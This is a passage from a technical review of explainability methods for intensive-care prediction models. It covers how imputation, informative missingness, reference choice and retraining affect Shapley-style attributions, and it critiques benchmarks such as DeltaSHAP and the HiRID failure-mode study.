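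Zero causes the same problem in standardised data, where it is the average of each variable. If the software also fills gaps with the average, a row of zeros can describe a patient with average results or one who was not tested.

### ISeeU's filled grid

*ISeeU*, by Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez (2019), is an early example of this problem. They knew of no earlier work that used Shapley values or approximations to them in intensive care. They trained a convolutional network on the first 48 hours of 22,413 stays in MIMIC-III. Its input was a grid of 16 measured variables and six fixed facts, such as age, copied into every hour. The network predicted death with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87. They explained its predictions with DeepLIFT, using zero, the average of each standardised variable, as the reference.

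On average, two-thirds of the cells for the 16 measured variables had no measurement behind them. The rates varied widely.

| Variable | Cells with no measurement | Average measured hours out of 48 | How the gaps were filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 7.5% | 44 | Nearest earlier or later value, then the mean |
| Urine output | 33% | 32 | The mean |
| Temperature | 66% | 16 | Nearest earlier or later value, then the mean |
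| Inspired oxygen | 83% | 8 | Last value, then a "normal" value |
| White cell count | 93% | 3 | Nearest earlier or later value, then the mean |
| Bilirubin | 98% | 0.8 | Nearest earlier or later value, then the mean |

A typical row of white cell counts therefore holds about three results and 45 copies. If hour 20 is red in that row, the attribution may belong to a blood sample from hour 14. Copies of the same result can also have different colors. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez noticed that facts that cannot change during the stay, such as admission after surgery, got different attributions at different hours, sometimes with opposite signs. They reasonably saw this as evidence that the network had learned nonlinear patterns.

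Backward filling creates a different problem because it copies a result into the hours before the measurement. If staff first measure the white cell count at hour 10, the software gives hours 0 to 9 the same value. Red shading at hour 2 then looks like an early warning, although the laboratory had no sample at the time. This doesn't give the network an unfair advantage in ISeeU, which makes its prediction after all 48 hours. In a network that updates its score every hour, the same step would leak future results into the training data, and the hospital could not repeat it at the bedside because those results would not exist yet.

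Cells filled with the mean have the opposite problem, because they equal the reference and DeepLIFT therefore gives them no credit. A third of the urine cells are filled this way. So are all 48 bilirubin cells for any patient without a result, and at least 15% of patients must have none, since the average is 0.85 measured hours per patient. The network may well have learned that an unbroken row of average bilirubin values means no doctor suspected a liver problem, but the row would be blank in the chart.

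The researchers filled the remaining gaps in inspired oxygen, the fraction of oxygen in the air a patient breathes, with a normal value of 0.2, roughly that of room air. The average measured value was 50%, because staff mostly record this variable for patients on extra oxygen. A patient with no record can therefore get a sizeable attribution for a value that nobody measured. Assuming room air is sensible, but if the code used 0.2 on the percentage scale of the paper's summary table, it would have recorded those patients as breathing almost no oxygen.

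### How imputation changes Shapley values

Imputation affects an explanation even when the analyst chooses the reference carefully, because it changes the model's training data, the values of the patient being explained, and the background records.

In *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) prove the effect of mean imputation for a linear model with one input. A value filled with the mean doesn't deviate from it, so its Shapley value is zero. A variable's importance is often measured as the mean absolute Shapley value across all patients, and every filled value adds a zero to that mean. If 93% of the values are filled this way and the slope stays the same, the measured importance falls to 7% of what complete data would give. Vo and colleagues add that gaps in the training data can also change the slope, so importance does not always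 fall.

They then deleted values at random from four complete datasets, none of them from intensive care, and compared several ways of filling the gaps. On California house prices with 20% of values missing, a method based on random forests gave the best predictions, but a method that assumes jointly normal data gave Shapley values closest to those from the complete data. Mean imputation predicted almost as well as the joint-normal method (an error of 0.254 against 0.239), but its Shapley values were more than three times as far off (0.175 against 0.054). A hospital that chooses its imputation method by predictive accuracy alone could easily miss a difference like this.

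Vo and colleagues also warn against using XGBoost, a tree-based model that accepts missing values, without filling in those values first, because its Shapley values were the furthest from the originals. This evidence is weaker because they describe the originals as coming from linear regression, a different kind of model. On the housing data, XGBoost's discrepancy was about 0.35 whether 20% or 80% of the values were missing. If missing data had caused the discrepancy, it should have grown as more values were missing, as it did on their diabetes data.

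Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, tested whether confidence intervals for a variable's SHAP importance are reliable after imputation. They compared single imputation, which fills each gap once, with multiple imputation, which fills it many times with different plausible values and combines the results. Over 1,000 repetitions of a simulation, the 95% intervals from single imputation usually contained the correct value well under 95% of the time, because the method treats guesses as measurements. Multiple imputation came close to 95% in most cases, though it could do worse when the chance of a gap depended on the missing value itself. This is likely in hospitals, where doctors skip tests that they expect to be normal.

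They also deleted 40% of the values in a wine-quality dataset. Mean imputation drastically reduced the importance of alcohol, the most important input, and narrowed the confidence interval compared with complete data, so a less accurate result looked more certain. For a single patient, the natural equivalent of multiple imputation is to explain several filled-in versions of the record and show how much each attribution varies across them.

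Blocks of data go missing when hospitals measure different variables. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, show that imputing these blocks before computing overall importance biases the value function by different amounts for different groups of inputs, so the errors do not cancel when the Shapley formula subtracts one group's score from another's. The mean squared error was up to 3.1 times that of methods without imputation. In their clinical data from several centers, imputation could be worse than ignoring every hospital with incomplete records. Their alternative, FUSHAP, starts from the hospital with complete data and uses the columns available at the others to reduce random error. It assumes that, given certain shared variables, the remaining inputs and the outcome behave alike at each site, and it excludes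 sites that don't appear to meet this assumption.

These studies all examine overall importance or ordinary tables. Neither Vo and colleagues nor Golchian and Wright tested forward filling or recurrent networks, so their numerical results do not carry over to hourly grids, although mean-filled values still receive zero credit there.

### Tests ordered because a doctor is worried

Doctors order a lactate test when they suspect shock, so the existence of a result is evidence about the patient's condition, regardless of the value. Statisticians call this informative missingness. Treating every missing value as a nuisance ignores this information.

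Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how strongly laboratory test orders were associated with survival, using the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of 272 common tests, whether the test was ordered, regardless of its result, was significantly associated with survival over three years. They also compared the timing of orders with the test results for 174 tests. For 118 of these, the time of day, day of the week and frequency of orders predicted survival more accurately than the results did. The effect may be smaller in an intensive care unit that tests everyone every morning, because the study included outpatients, for whom a test is a stronger sign of concern.

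The 2024 review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* notes that staff collect routine samples early in the morning so that the results are ready for the ward round, while a patient with alarming symptoms may have blood drawn at any time. A lactate test at 03:00 can therefore be a bad sign even if the result is normal. The review also describes a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' glucose that researchers first attributed to biology. Later work showed that the rhythm arose at least partly because staff sampled the sicker patients more often.

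Sicker patients also have more recorded data. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,000 patients who had anesthesia. Those with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. A study that keeps only well-documented patients, or draws its background data from them, therefore compares each patient with an unusually sick group, and the signs of the attributions depend on that comparison.

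Some networks receive the pattern of testing as an input. GRU-D, which Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, is a GRU with two additions for each variable: a missingness indicator $m_t$, which is 1 if staff measured the variable at time $t$ and 0 if not, and the time $\delta_t$ since the last measurement. It replaces forward filling with a value that drifts back towards the variable's average $\bar x$:

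$$\hat x_t=m_tx_t+(1-m_t)\bigl[\gamma_t\,x_{\text{last}}+(1-\gamma_t)\,\bar x\bigr],\qquad \gamma_t=e^{-\max(0,\,w\delta_t+b)}.$$

Training sets $w$ and $b$, which determine how fast an old result loses its influence. With $w=0.1$ per hour and $b=0$, a lactate of 8.0 has a weight of about one half after seven hours. If the average lactate is 2.5, the network receives 5.2. GRU-D also decays its memory of earlier rows and feeds the indicators into its gates, so whether a test was done can change the score directly.

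Che and colleagues found that how often a variable was missing in MIMIC-III correlated with death and with diagnoses. They argue that a network given only mean-filled or forward-filled values cannot distinguish measured values from imputed ones. This is true of a single cell, but a long run of identical values reveals the imputation. Even without missingness indicators, a network can therefore learn something about how often staff tested a patient, and the explanation chart will attribute the contribution of that information to the laboratory value.

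### Dividing credit between a result and its indicator

If the indicator is a separate input, the Shapley calculation divides credit between the fact that staff measured lactate and the value they found. For example, a network might add 0.06 to the score if staff measured lactate, then add 0.04 for each mmol/L above 2.5 or subtract 0.04 for each mmol/L below it. If the indicator is 0, the network ignores the value. The reference is a patient whose lactate nobody measured, with 2.5 filled in.

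For a patient with a measured lactate of 5.0, the total to divide between the value and its indicator is 0.16. Revealing the value first adds nothing, because it doesn't affect the network's output until the indicator is on. Revealing it second adds 0.10. The value therefore gets the average of 0 and 0.10, which is 0.05, and the indicator gets the average of 0.06 and 0.16, which is 0.11.

| Way of dividing the credit | Lactate 5.0: tested | Lactate 5.0: result | Lactate 1.5: tested | Lactate 1.5: result |
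|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, both orders | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Two inputs, indicator always first | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| One combined input | +0.16 in total | | +0.02 in total | |

The ordinary Shapley division gives the indicator twice as much credit as an alarmingly high result. Half of its orderings include an impossible record, with a lactate of 5.0 that nobody measured. Combining the indicator and the value into one input avoids that record, but it makes the other patient's reassuring lactate of 1.5 look harmful. Counting only the orderings in which the indicator comes first seems the best choice here, because a doctor requests a test before seeing the result. It also gives the same amounts as the description of the network. This is a small application of asymmetric Shapley values and requires no other causal knowledge.

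An indicator's attribution reflects what the network has learned about staff behavior as well as patients. If the unit starts measuring every patient's lactate every four hours, a test will no longer suggest that staff are worried about a patient, but the network will still add 0.06 each time. Charting the indicator separately would at least let someone notice the problem.

### How DeltaSHAP explains a change in risk

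ISeeU explains a score at one moment. Staff who monitor a patient often want to know why the score has just changed, since a risk of 40% is more worrying if it was 10% an hour ago than if it was 70%. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) is designed to explain such changes, and assigns credit only to the measurements that have just arrived.

Let $H$ be the earlier rows of the lookback window and $X_T^S$ the newest row when only the new measurements in the group $S$ are available. The method fills the others in the way the network's preprocessing would, which for the LSTM in their experiments means forward filling. The total to explain and the value function are

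$$\Delta=F(H,X_T)-F(H,X_T^{\varnothing}),\qquad v(S)=F(H,X_T^{S})-F(H,X_T^{\varnothing}),$$

where $X_T^{\varnothing}$ is a newest row made entirely of old values. DeltaSHAP then draws 25 random orders of the new measurements, reveals them one at a time in each order, and averages the change that each one makes:

$$\hat\phi_j=\frac1{25}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(S_{\pi,j}\cup\{j\})-v(S_{\pi,j})\bigr].$$

$S_{\pi,j}$ contains the measurements that precede $j$ in the order $\pi$. A fall in oxygen saturation from 92% to 60% gets a large positive attribution in one example, and a recovery from 60% to 98% gets a negative one in another. The reference is the patient's own recent past, which suits the question much better than an average patient or a grid of zeros.

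If a network receives only forward-filled values, a dangerous but unchanged result gets no credit. Suppose a patient's lactate was 8.0 at 07:00 and is 8.0 again at 14:00. The 14:00 cell holds 8.0 whether the new result is present or absent, so every difference in the formula is zero, and so is the attribution. The zero correctly shows that the value didn't change, but a nurse could take the empty bar to mean that lactate isn't a problem. In a GRU-D with the settings above, an absent result would leave 5.2 in the cell and turn the indicator off, so the same new result could get substantial credit. The patient's lactate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how each network handles gaps.

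The total $\Delta$ also differs from the change that staff see on the screen. Kim and colleagues describe $\Delta$ as the difference between consecutive predictions, but $F(H,X_T^{\varnothing})$ already includes another hour of old values. Suppose the predicted risk was 0.30 at 13:00. At 14:00, the network would predict 0.34 if all the old values continued, because the patient's blood pressure has now been low for longer. With the new measurements, it predicts 0.40. The screen shows a rise of 0.10, but DeltaSHAP explains only 0.06. The remaining 0.04 comes from the passage of time, and persistent problems such as the lactate of 8.0 are likely to contribute to it.

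DeltaSHAP's rescaling step has no effect. After averaging, DeltaSHAP multiplies all the attributions by $\Delta/\sum_k\hat\phi_k$ so that they sum to $\Delta$, but they already do. Within one order, each step starts at the score where the previous step ended, so the changes add up to $v(\text{all})-v(\varnothing)=\Delta$. The average of 25 such orders has the same total, so the factor is always 1.

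If a new heart rate adds 0.04 when it comes first and 0.10 when it comes second, and a new saturation adds 0.10 first and 0.16 second, their exact Shapley values are 0.07 and 0.13. If the heart rate comes first in 13 of the 25 sampled orders, the estimates are 0.0688 and 0.1312. These already sum to the correct total of 0.20, so rescaling doesn't correct the small sampling errors. Rescaling can also do harm when the attributions cancel out, as with +0.05 and −0.05, because the factor is then zero divided by zero.

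Kim and colleagues got identical results with and without rescaling. They explain that rescaling preserves the ranking of the inputs, which their tests depend on. This is true, but the ranking would also stay the same if rescaling had no effect. Rescaling would matter in a version that sampled separate orders for each measurement.

**The evaluation favors the method's own reference.** The main test deletes up to a quarter of the new measurements, starting with those that have the largest attributions, and adds up how far the predicted probability moves; a higher total is better. Kim and colleagues ran it with an LSTM on two tasks, predicting deterioration within 24 hours in MIMIC-III and sepsis within 12 hours in the PhysioNet 2019 data.

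| Method | Replacement for absent values | MIMIC-III (×10⁻⁴) | PhysioNet 2019 (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaSHAP | Forward-filled values | 22.6 | 3.7 |
| DeepLIFT | Zeros | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | Zeros | 13.5 | 2.3 |
| Augmented occlusion | Values from the training data | 13.1 | 3.3 |
| GradientSHAP | Zeros | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| DeltaSHAP without forward filling | Zeros | 8.5 | Not reported |

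DeltaSHAP beats the next-best method by 62% on MIMIC-III and 13% on PhysioNet. However, the test deletes a measurement by forward filling, and DeltaSHAP treats a measurement as absent in the same way. Deleting a measurement that equals the previous one cannot change the score in this test, and DeltaSHAP always ranks such a measurement last. A method with a reference of zero may rightly rank it first and lose points for doing so. The last row shows how much the reference matters, since DeltaSHAP falls below both DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients when it uses zeros.

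Kim and colleagues attribute part of their method's advantage to the way Shapley values capture interactions between measurements, but their results suggest that this contributes a small amount at most. A single random order scored 22.1 on MIMIC-III, and averaging over 25 orders scored 22.6. The reference therefore accounts for nearly all of the advantage. A fairer comparison would give Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT the same forward-filled row as their reference, which takes little extra work.

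The paper's claim that DeltaSHAP consistently outperforms every other method is also too strong. DeltaSHAP ranked fourth on MIMIC-III for how much deletion changed the area under the ROC curve, and third on a similar measure for PhysioNet. The claim that it is 33% faster is based on a time of 0.02 seconds per prediction, against 0.03 for the fastest alternatives, but another table in the paper lists 0.05 seconds for DeltaSHAP with the same 25 orders. Either time is short enough for a bedside monitor.

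## A circulatory failure model whose attributions change within five minutes

A monitor that updates its risk score every few minutes must update its explanation as often. Staff could hardly use these explanations if the highlighted measurements kept changing while the patient stayed the same. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, report such changes for GradientSHAP and several related methods. They blame the methods and recommend learned masks instead, but some of the change could come from how they compared the explanations, and some from the network itself.

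### Fourteen methods and two patients

The data come from HiRID, a database of more than 33,000 intensive care admissions in Bern, Switzerland. Each patient's grid has 231 variables and 2,016 five-minute steps (seven days), for a total of 465,696 cells. A patient is in circulatory failure when lactate is above 2 mmol/L and either mean blood pressure is below 65 mmHg or the patient is receiving a vasoactive drug, which acts on the heart or blood vessels. At every step, the network predicts whether failure will begin within 12 hours, unless the patient is already in failure.

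The network is a small version of CrossFormer, an attention-based design that cuts each variable's series into segments. Yadav and Subbian added a mask to stop it from attending to later steps. The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.972. They applied 14 explanation methods to its predictions for two patients who had complete seven-day records and more than one episode of circulatory failure. Most of the methods produce a separate map of attributions for each prediction, so the researchers compared the maps for two neighboring steps in each patient, 199 and 200 in one and 1,099 and 1,100 in the other.

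The attribution maps from GradientSHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and their variants changed sharply from one time step to the next. These methods also assigned most of the attribution to the current step and almost none to earlier ones. Yadav and Subbian consider both results failures, because a patient's condition should not change much in five minutes and because such maps don't show what led to the episode.

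This is weak evidence for a general claim about 14 methods. The researchers compared the maps by eye, without a similarity measure, and did not report the predicted risks at the steps they compared. Both patients were already in circulatory failure at those steps, a state that the prediction task excludes. The network's outputs there have no correct answer, so it was presumably never trained on them directly.

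A patient's data can also change in important ways within five minutes. A new lactate result may arrive, or mean arterial pressure may fall from 66 to 64 mmHg and cross the threshold in the definition of failure. Nguyen and Guilloux argue that explanations of dynamic predictions should change as new measurements come in. A large change in attributions is suspicious only if the inputs and the score have barely changed.

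### Whether the latest row deserves the credit

A cell-by-cell comparison can show a difference between two maps even when the patient, the score and the network's rule are the same. Suppose a network adds 0.10 to its score for each mmol/L by which the current lactate exceeds 2.5, and ignores all earlier rows. A patient has a lactate of 5.0 at 14:00, which the software carries forward to 14:05. The 14:00 map gives +0.25 to the 14:00 cell. The 14:05 map gives +0.25 to the 14:05 cell and nothing to the 14:00 cell, so the two maps have no highlighted cell in common.

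The two maps become identical if we align them by the age of each measurement, so that current measurements are compared with current measurements. Summing each variable's attributions over time also makes them identical. Yadav and Subbian write that it is unclear how to combine maps from different steps, but either of these simple methods would have helped show how much of the change went beyond a one-column shift.

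The concentration of credit on the latest row may also be correct, because a network trained for this task may make little use of earlier rows. The task comes from *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021), which forward-filled the inputs, so the latest row contains the last known value of every variable that staff have measured. A tree-based model that received only this row had an area under the ROC curve of 0.912, slightly better than the 0.907 of the best deep network with the full history. Shortening the history given to two deep networks did not make them worse at predicting circulatory failure, but it did affect their predictions of respiratory failure.

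CrossFormer may be different because it was far more accurate. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a more demanding measure when an outcome is rare, was 0.68, against 0.35 for the Transformer that Yadav and Subbian trained as a comparison. *On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series* (Kuznetsova, Pace and colleagues, 2023) reported a best score of 0.41 on the same task. CrossFormer must be using something that the other networks missed. If that is a pattern in the earlier rows, the blank maps fail to show it.

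One could test how much the older data affects the network's output by replacing everything older than an hour with reference values and running the network again. For a fuller answer, one could treat the old and recent rows as two units and compute their exact Shapley values from four scores, as TimeSHAP does when it prunes.

### Credit for measurements from the future

Yadav and Subbian also report that occlusion, ablation and permutation gave credit to time steps after the prediction. These methods alter parts of the input and record how the output changes. The researchers object that this lets future information influence the explanation of past events. But if the network really has no access to later steps, these methods should not be able to give them credit.

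Revealing a cell from a later step then never changes the score, so the cell is a null player and its exact Shapley value is zero. This holds with a single reference and with the interventional value function. The conditional value function can give credit to a later blood pressure, because that reading helps predict the current one. Integrated Gradients gives the later cell zero because the output's gradient with respect to it is zero.

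Any other result must come from the set-up or from a network that does see the future. There are several possible causes:

- Occlusion often alters a whole window of cells and gives them all the same credit. A window that covers both the current step and later ones would spread credit into the future. This cannot explain the results for ablation and permutation, which, according to the paper, altered one cell at a time.
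- If the software left dropout on, which randomly switches off parts of a network, the output would vary even without a change to the input. This would fit the researchers' description of some maps as resembling Gaussian noise.
- A color scale that adjusts to the largest value in a map can make tiny rounding errors visible.
- The mask may leak. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) explains that CrossFormer turns each segment of a series into a vector before it applies attention. A mask that blocks later segments can still let a prediction use later steps within its own segment.

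A leak could also help explain CrossFormer's unusual accuracy. The paper does not give the segment length or report a test for leaks. A simple test would be to turn dropout off, change every value after step $t$, and check that the score at $t$ stays exactly the same.

The segments could explain the sudden changes between maps. If each segment has four steps and counting starts at zero, steps 199 and 200 fall into different segments, and so do steps 1,099 and 1,100. The newest measurement would then move from the last position in one segment to the first position in the next, where the network may treat it differently. If it does, the changes between maps would correctly reflect sudden changes in the network's behavior.

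### Learned masks

Yadav and Subbian prefer two methods, DynaMask and ExtremalMask, which learn a score for every cell by altering parts of the input and observing how the network's predictions change. For both patients, these scores varied smoothly over time and rose before or near the start of an episode.

However, each mask covers the whole week, whereas GradientSHAP produces a new map for each prediction. The masks were therefore never tested by comparing neighboring predictions, a test the other methods failed. DynaMask's training also rewards smoothness, so a smooth mask is little evidence of how the network behaves. If a network reacts to a single spike in heart rate, a faithful map should have a spike as well. The scores also have no sign, so they cannot show whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk.

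Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, compared such methods on mortality prediction in MIMIC-III. They removed the 50 highest-ranked cells one at a time and added up the changes in the prediction. Integrated Gradients scored 0.342 and ExtremalMask 0.204, where higher is better. ExtremalMask did better on an older measure that removes a tenth of the cells at once. Removing the cells it ranked highest changed 7% of the predicted classes, compared with 2.6% for Integrated Gradients. Jang and colleagues argue that the older measure is unfair to signed methods, because removing cells with opposite effects together lets those effects cancel. Since the two measures rank the methods differently, masks are not clearly more faithful than Integrated Gradients.

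*Monte Carlo ExtremalMask* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025), by the same researchers, used dropout to sample many masks and found that randomness made them inconsistent too. It added terms to the training objective to reduce this variation.

### One thousand attention models

Yadav and Subbian studied a different kind of instability in *When Attention Fails* (2025). They trained an attention-based LSTM 1,000 times from different random starting weights to predict death and classify patients by severity. The attention weights for the same patient differed markedly between networks, which did not consistently focus on the same cells. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) had found similar instability in convolutional networks and LSTMs, especially on a diabetes dataset from MIMIC. It also found that averaging a network's weights during training made its attention more stable.

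A doctor should therefore not take a high attention weight on the 03:00 lactate as a fact about the patient, since another network of the same design might give a high weight to something else. Two networks can reach similar predictions in different ways, for instance by reading the same forward-filled lactate from different cells, and their different explanations would then both be right. The inconsistency is therefore not necessarily evidence against faithfulness, although Yadav and Subbian treat it that way. Conversely, 1,000 networks could agree on their attention weights even if the weights were a poor guide to what determines the output.

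Testing faithfulness requires changing a network's internals or design. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) compares ordinary LSTMs with versions that must give every position equal attention. If the restricted version predicts just as well, the task didn't require the learned attention weights, and there is less reason to interpret them.

### Shapley values across architectures and training runs

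Attention weights and Shapley values are different quantities, so the 1,000 LSTMs do not show how much Shapley values vary. In *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025) compared SHAP values across model designs, using simulated data in which they knew the rule behind each outcome. Each of the 100,000 simulated people had yearly counts, from birth to age 16, of three kinds of childhood adversity, labeled Loss, SES (socioeconomic status) and Dynamic.

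In one of the harder scenarios, a person got the disease if a Dynamic event came before the first Loss event and no SES event occurred. Four deep networks learned this rule almost perfectly, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.989 to nearly 1, but their explanations disagreed. InceptionTime, a convolutional network with the highest area of all (0.9998), gave negative SHAP values to all the Dynamic events of one person with the disease, although the disease required one. For a person with an SES event, which prevents the disease, some models gave the event a negative value and many gave it a value near zero.

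Coupland and colleagues conclude that SHAP values often fail to match causal relationships. The negative values for Dynamic events point to a more specific problem. Under the simulated rule, adding a Dynamic event can never prevent the disease, so the rule's exact interventional Shapley values for these events would be zero or positive with any background. If the software used the interventional definition, the negative values must come from approximation error or from the network departing from the rule. The network could be nearly perfect on real histories and still depart from the rule on grids that mix two people's histories.

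The researchers used three random seeds to measure accuracy but compared SHAP values only across model designs. The clearest measurements of variation between training runs come from models that do not process sequences. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports results from 50 tree-based models trained on breast cancer data. For four pairs of features with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, the order of importance within the pair flipped in 28 to 48% of cases, where a random order would give 50%. Each ranking could be correct for its own model, but a new training run might reverse it.

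Importance rankings of clinical risk factors also vary between models. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) examined an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined, on data from the Framingham heart study. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the two most important inputs in one member of the ensemble but ranked at the bottom in some others. *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (2021) examined 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions on MIMIC data. Their average ranking of the variables differed from the best model's, and some good models relied heavily on creatinine. Neighboring hours of a vital sign are often as closely correlated as the breast cancer features, so rankings of single cells probably change at least as much when an LSTM is retrained.

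### Telling the sources of variation apart

Two attributions can differ because of random sampling in the explanation method, the training of the network, or a change in the patient, and testing for each cause requires a different experiment.

| What to repeat | What to keep fixed | What the differences show |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation, with a new random seed | Network, patient's grid, reference | Sampling error |
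| The training, then a precise explanation | Patient's grid, reference | Variation between trained networks |
| A precise explanation at the next time step | Network, reference | The network's response to new data and to the passage of time |

For one patient and one reference, suppose the method averages over $K$ independent random orders of revealing the inputs. The total variance of an estimated attribution $\hat\phi$ is then

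$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi)=\operatorname{Var}_m(\phi_m)+\frac{E_m[\sigma_m^2]}{K}.$$

Here $\phi_m$ is the exact attribution for trained network $m$, and $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of an input's contribution across orderings of the inputs. More sampling shrinks only the second term. Similarly, *The best way to select features?* (2020) finds that feature rankings from tree models vary when researchers train the trees on different parts of the data, even though SHAP has an algorithm for trees that has no random error.

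Sampling error alone can reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose a heart rate adds 0.30 to the score when it comes before lactate and subtracts 0.20 when it comes after, so its exact Shapley value is +0.05. With 25 random orders, the estimate is negative in about 11% of runs and exactly zero in another 10%. With 100 orders, it is negative in fewer than 2%. Bento and colleagues found with TimeSHAP that real sequence models can be much noisier.

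Sampling error cannot fully explain the changing maps in the HiRID study. Yadav and Subbian saw the same problem with Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which use no random sampling when the reference is fixed. For GradientSHAP, they could have repeated the calculation at step 199 to see how much the map changed without new data. Using the same random draws at both steps would also have removed some of the noise.

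Variation between trained networks needs a different response, which depends on whether the hospital uses one network or several. If it uses one, the explanation should describe that network, because averaging over others would hide its peculiarities. If it uses the average score of ten networks, then by the linearity axiom each input's attribution is the average of its attributions in the ten. An input that gets +0.10 in five networks and −0.10 in the other five therefore gets zero. This is correct for the combined score, but the chart should also show the spread, because readers could otherwise take the zero to mean that none of the networks used the input.

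## Deletion tests on hospital records and what they show about a model's reasoning

A method can give the same wrong attribution every time, so stable attributions are not necessarily faithful to the network. Researchers usually check faithfulness with a deletion test. They delete the inputs ranked highest by the explanation and see how much the prediction changes, then delete those ranked lowest and see whether the prediction stays the same. As in a Shapley calculation, deleting a value means replacing it with another.

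### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to the class it originally predicted, such as death. For the top $q$ percent of inputs, the two standard measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\text{ without the top }q\%),$$
$$\text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(x\text{ with only the top }q\%).$$

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. PyHealth, an open-source library for clinical prediction models, averages each measure over several values of $q$, by default 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50.

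In the example from the first section, the risk was 0.20 with a high heart rate alone, 0.30 with a high lactate alone and 0.60 with both. The table compares the two possible rankings when the test deletes or keeps one input. The last column gives a single score, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency).

| Ranked first | Risk without it | Comprehensiveness | Risk with it alone | Sufficiency | Combined score |
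|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Heart rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The ranking that puts lactate first scores better, which agrees with the Shapley values of 0.30 and 0.20. But the test uses only the order of the attributions. Values of 0.49 and 0.01 would get the same result, so a good score does not show that the attributions are the right size.

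### Two benchmarks on intensive care and hospital data

In March 2026, Fan and colleagues applied the combined score to StageNet, a Transformer, and StageNet with attention, the three networks described in the first section. Each network predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in people with diabetes), which gives nine pairs of network and task. The researchers explained the networks' predictions for about 1,000 randomly chosen samples from MIMIC-IV and counted the pairs in which one method beat another.

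| Method | Beat random ranking | Beat KernelSHAP | Beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | – | 2 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Gradient-weighted attention combines a network's attention weights with the gradients of its output, so a weight counts for more if changing it would change the prediction. The method requires attention layers, so it has only six pairs.

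KernelSHAP's ranking clearly contains some information about the networks. If each pair were an independent coin toss, a method would win all nine about once in 500 attempts. The other comparisons are less certain. By chance, Integrated Gradients would beat KernelSHAP at least seven times in 9% of attempts, and gradient-weighted attention would beat Integrated Gradients at least four times in 34%. The pairs also share patients and networks, so they provide less evidence than independent tosses would.

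Gradient-weighted attention did worst on the Transformer's length-of-stay predictions. Fan and colleagues suggest that this was because the Transformer had learned the task poorly, but a faithful method should describe a bad model as accurately as a good one.

The difference in computing time is larger. Explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would take an estimated 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 with LIME. The paper's relative speeds imply about 41 hours for Integrated Gradients and about three for gradient-weighted attention. Fan and colleagues call KernelSHAP computationally infeasible for such data and advise against it. Their advice is reasonable for a study of a whole population, but 300 hours is about eight seconds per patient, which is tolerable for explaining a single alert.

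*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a second comparison, using more than 130 variables from the first 48 hours of intensive care stays. A measurement was deleted by replacing it with the patient's nearest value in time for the same variable. The table gives the results for a Transformer that predicts death. Comprehensiveness is averaged over deleting 5 to 50% of the measurements, and sufficiency is calculated by keeping only the top 10%.

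| Method | MIMIC-III: comprehensiveness | MIMIC-III: sufficiency | MIMIC-IV: comprehensiveness | MIMIC-IV: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.086 | 0.168 | 0.070 | 0.064 |
| DynaMask | 0.028 | 0.108 | 0.038 | 0.059 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.025 |
| Random ranking | 0.001 | 0.056 | 0.004 | 0.056 |

The two measures nearly reverse the order of the Shapley-based methods. GradientSHAP scores far better than TimeSHAP on comprehensiveness but has the worst sufficiency in the table. On MIMIC-III, keeping only the 10% of measurements that GradientSHAP ranked highest changed the prediction three times as much as keeping a random 10%. Reporting only one of the measures could therefore make either method look better.

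TimeSHAP's comprehensiveness is low, probably because it estimates attributions for single cells only where an important variable meets an important time step, so it cannot rank most of the grid. On another network in the same study, deleting TimeSHAP's top 10% of measurements changed the prediction by 0.027, and deleting 50% changed it by only 0.039.

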